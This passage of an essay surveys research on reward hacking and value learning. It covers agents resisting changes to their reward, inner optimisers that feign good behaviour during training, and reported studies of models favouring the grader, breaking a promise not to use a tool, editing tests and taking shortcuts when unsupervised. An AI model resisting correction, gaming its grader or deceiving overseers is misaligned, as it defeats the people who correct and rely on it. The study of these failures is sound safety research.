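Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

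It therefore counts whatever its future reward functions will give it. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores the same future with the function it has now:

Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

Suppose the cleaning robot can clean two rooms a day, earns a point for each, and could replace its scoring program with one that always gives 3 points a day. Over ten days, the usual kind of planner expects 20 points from cleaning and 30 from replacing the program. The other kind scores both futures with its present program, which gives 20 points for cleaning and none for leaving the house dirty, so the robot keeps cleaning.

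This makes the robot harder to correct. Suppose its program rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, and the owners want to change it to reward cleaning only the kitchen. If the robot foresees that the change would make it clean the kitchen instead, which is worth nothing under its present program, it has a reason to stop them. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if it would always pursue its present reward. It expects the same score with or without the change, so it has no reason to interfere, though it may start jobs that it later abandons. An agent with a constantly changing reward network would need something like this.

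Neither version deals with the paint shaker. The coach's current reward function reads the step tracker, so a plan that shakes the tracker gets full reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest handling false inputs by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its sensors.

Byrnes points out that people also judge plans by their present values. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, however rewarding the drug would be. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward to match their values. That is good for them, but an agent that did the same would take control of its goals away from its designers.

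### Goals that form during training

Designers build a value function on purpose, and it goes wrong when its forecasts are inaccurate. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a different possibility, which they called mesa-optimisation. Training searches for network weights that score well, and the network it produces may also search through possible actions, using an objective that nobody gave it. That inner objective only has to produce good behaviour in the situations that arise in training.

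Goal misgeneralisation does not require an inner search. The video-game agent that ran past its coin may simply have learned to keep moving right.

An inner optimiser that could detect that it was in training would be especially hard to correct. Whatever its objective, it would have a reason to score well, because a low score would lead to changes in its weights. User feedback could not distinguish it from an agent that shared the user's aims, because both would be rated well. This could happen even if the reward network captured exactly what the user wanted.

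### Which premises carry the weight

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader doubted that developers could build extremely capable agents without first solving reward hacking. The reader argued that if agents that automate AI research learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, progress will stall until someone fixes the reward. Byrnes answered that users can wait for results before giving any reward. For example, someone who asks an agent to earn a billion dollars can withhold the reward until the money is in the bank and the checks are complete. Rewarding the agent this way would make it better at earning money without making it care about its user.

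Byrnes's answer is convincing for work that people can check afterwards, so commercial pressure alone may not force developers to solve alignment. It is less convincing for work whose faults people may never discover. Byrnes accepts this limit for alignment research, where an agent could earn its reward with a persuasive but mistaken argument.

Another reader argued that an agent's values form while it is still too weak to coerce anyone, when any attempt would earn negative feedback. Byrnes compared this to expecting a chess program to learn that losing its queen is bad and therefore never discover a queen sacrifice. But a chess program can try millions of sacrifices without consequence, whereas an agent that tries to coerce its user and fails may not get a second chance. Byrnes's objection therefore applies only to an agent that can succeed at an unfamiliar plan on its first attempt. Byrnes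 expects such agents, but says that nobody has yet invented the algorithms for them.

The argument depends less on the value function. Byrnes concedes that an agent that never stops learning will correct most of its wrong forecasts by acting on them, except those about irreversible actions and situations it deliberately avoids.

Much more depends on the claim that every setting of the reward network is dangerous. If some settings were safe, feedback might find one while the agent was still easy to correct. Byrnes supports the claim with examples, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a more general argument. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, whatever actions produced them. Write r* for the designers' true preferences and r̂ for the reward the agent maximises. If the designers communicate their preferences in a message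 of k bits, then

k ≥ I(r*; r̂),

where I(r*; r̂) is the amount of information that r̂ contains about r*. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a very capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless this amount is impractically large. By a catastrophe they mean a result well below what the designers could expect without the agent's help. An agent that acts at random is harmless under these conditions, because doing great damage takes skill. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces useful results.

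This result counts against Silver and Sutton's hope that a small amount of human data will support a large amount of autonomous learning. But it applies to a fixed reward, and the reward they propose changes. Each user complaint adds information about a plan the agent has tried, which is more useful than as much information about plans it would never consider. Their strongest defence is therefore that feedback keeps arriving, which holds only as long as the agent cannot control the feedback. In a footnote, they suggest viewing user feedback as the agent's single overall reward. On that view, the top-level goal is fixed, and the result may apply to it.

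### Treating a stated reward as evidence

An agent might avoid the paint shaker if it did not take its reward literally. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats a stated reward as evidence of what its designers want. They chose that reward with certain situations in mind, so it may be a poor guide elsewhere. The agent gives each possible true reward w a probability:

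P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) P(w)

Here w̃ is the stated reward and P(w) is the agent's initial belief. P(w̃ | w) is higher if an agent that pursued w̃ in the original situations would also score well under w.

Suppose the coach assigns a probability of one half to its user caring about recorded steps and one half to the user caring about actual walking. The stated reward fits both, because the two are the same as long as the user wears the tracker. Counting only steps, the paint shaker is worth 60 points if recorded steps matter and 0 if walking matters, while a walk of 10,000 steps is worth 10 either way. The paint shaker still has the higher average value, 30 compared with 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with cautious planning. A coach that compares worst cases chooses the walk, because its worst case is 10 and the paint shaker's is 0. In their small grid worlds,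 such agents avoided lava that the designers had not considered when they wrote the reward.

This answers part of Byrnes's objection, because the agent now has a reason to distrust a measurement in unfamiliar conditions. But it works only if the agent has already considered the right alternative aim. A coach that never considered walking as the true aim would still use the paint shaker. Caution also discourages unfamiliar strategies, including those that could lead to the discoveries Silver and Sutton hope for.

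### Helping people judge

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling to help people judge agents. A network learns a reward from a user's judgements, and an agent trains on that reward. Agents trained this way then help the user judge work on harder tasks. If the task is to design a computer chip, for example, one assistant might measure the chip's speed, another estimate the heat it gives off, and another look for security flaws. This differs from the 2016 proposal for hierarchical oversight, which divided up the work rather than the judging.

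Leike and colleagues assume that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Even if they are right, errors may build up when assistants with flawed rewards help to train the next ones. An assistant could catch the paint shaker by comparing the recorded steps with the user's heart rate, but help with judging would not protect a user from force. In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that checking is easier than solving in many fields. Byrnes doubted that this holds for alignment research, where long-running disagreements show that wrong arguments can convince people.

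### Whether training makes models aim at the grader

Researchers cannot yet test the superhuman agents that Byrnes describes, but they can test whether reinforcement learning makes current models aim to satisfy whatever grades them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend.

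The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and the other copy would learn the reverse. The researchers did not put these preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test. If R is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the measure is

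Δ = logit R(the grader prefers single) − logit R(users prefer single),

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

To validate the method, they built three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to favour the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right favourite in most tests, but the version that favoured users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

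They then studied four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's choices favored the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed little. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep its word or use the tool to finish the job. The documents attributed opposite preferences to the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

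| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the job finished changed little. The model became much more honest when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. This is partly encouraging for Silver and Sutton, because a model that follows its grader will respond when someone corrects the grader. But the model was ignoring what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted, and its honesty might not last if it thought nobody was grading.

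Models that had learned to cheat also became more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks in which they could edit the tests. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

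The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run and mostly short programming tasks, and none of the models defined its own reward. Reward-seeking could do more harm in a model that grades its own work or writes its own reward code, because such a model has more information about its grader and some control over it, but the experiment did not test this. Self-grading models can collapse even if they have no beliefs about the grader, so their collapse alone is not evidence of reward-seeking.

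### Grid worlds with a hidden score

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a 2017 set of small grid worlds for language models. Some of the tasks have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In the boat race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. In another task, taking a shortcut reduces the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always reduces the hidden score. In a third, the agent can water tomatoes or use a bucket that makes them all look watered. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but did not explain the goal.

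| Model | Task | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the task | Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the task | Tomatoes | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | Supervisor | about 40 | about 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | Boat race | about 22 | about 0 |

In the supervisor task, the models that had not been trained on it took the shortcut even when the supervisor was present, although the gap looks like misbehaviour while the supervisor was away. Good scores could mislead too. In a task that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, a Qwen model scored well because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect.

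Before training, the Qwen2.5 models did badly on both measures, with no comparable gap between the two scores. Training on the observed reward created the gap. In the boat race, the models learned to step on and off a single arrow, much as the CoastRunners boat circled in its lagoon. Çağatan and Zhao tried crediting individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves, and rewarding varied output, but none of these led the models to the intended strategy. Larger models did not reliably find it either.

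Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to too little exploration, because the models quickly found a nearby source of reward and never tried the better strategy. Byrnes fears almost the opposite, an agent that searches widely and finds plans its designers never imagined. The models also failed partly because they did not know the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, though another Qwen3 model reached 48 without being told.

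The designers fixed the observed reward in advance, and no user gave feedback during training, so the study tests only the lower level of Silver and Sutton's plan. A user who watched the boat step back and forth would see the fault at once and could change the reward. Byrnes also expects this repair to work on agents of this ability.
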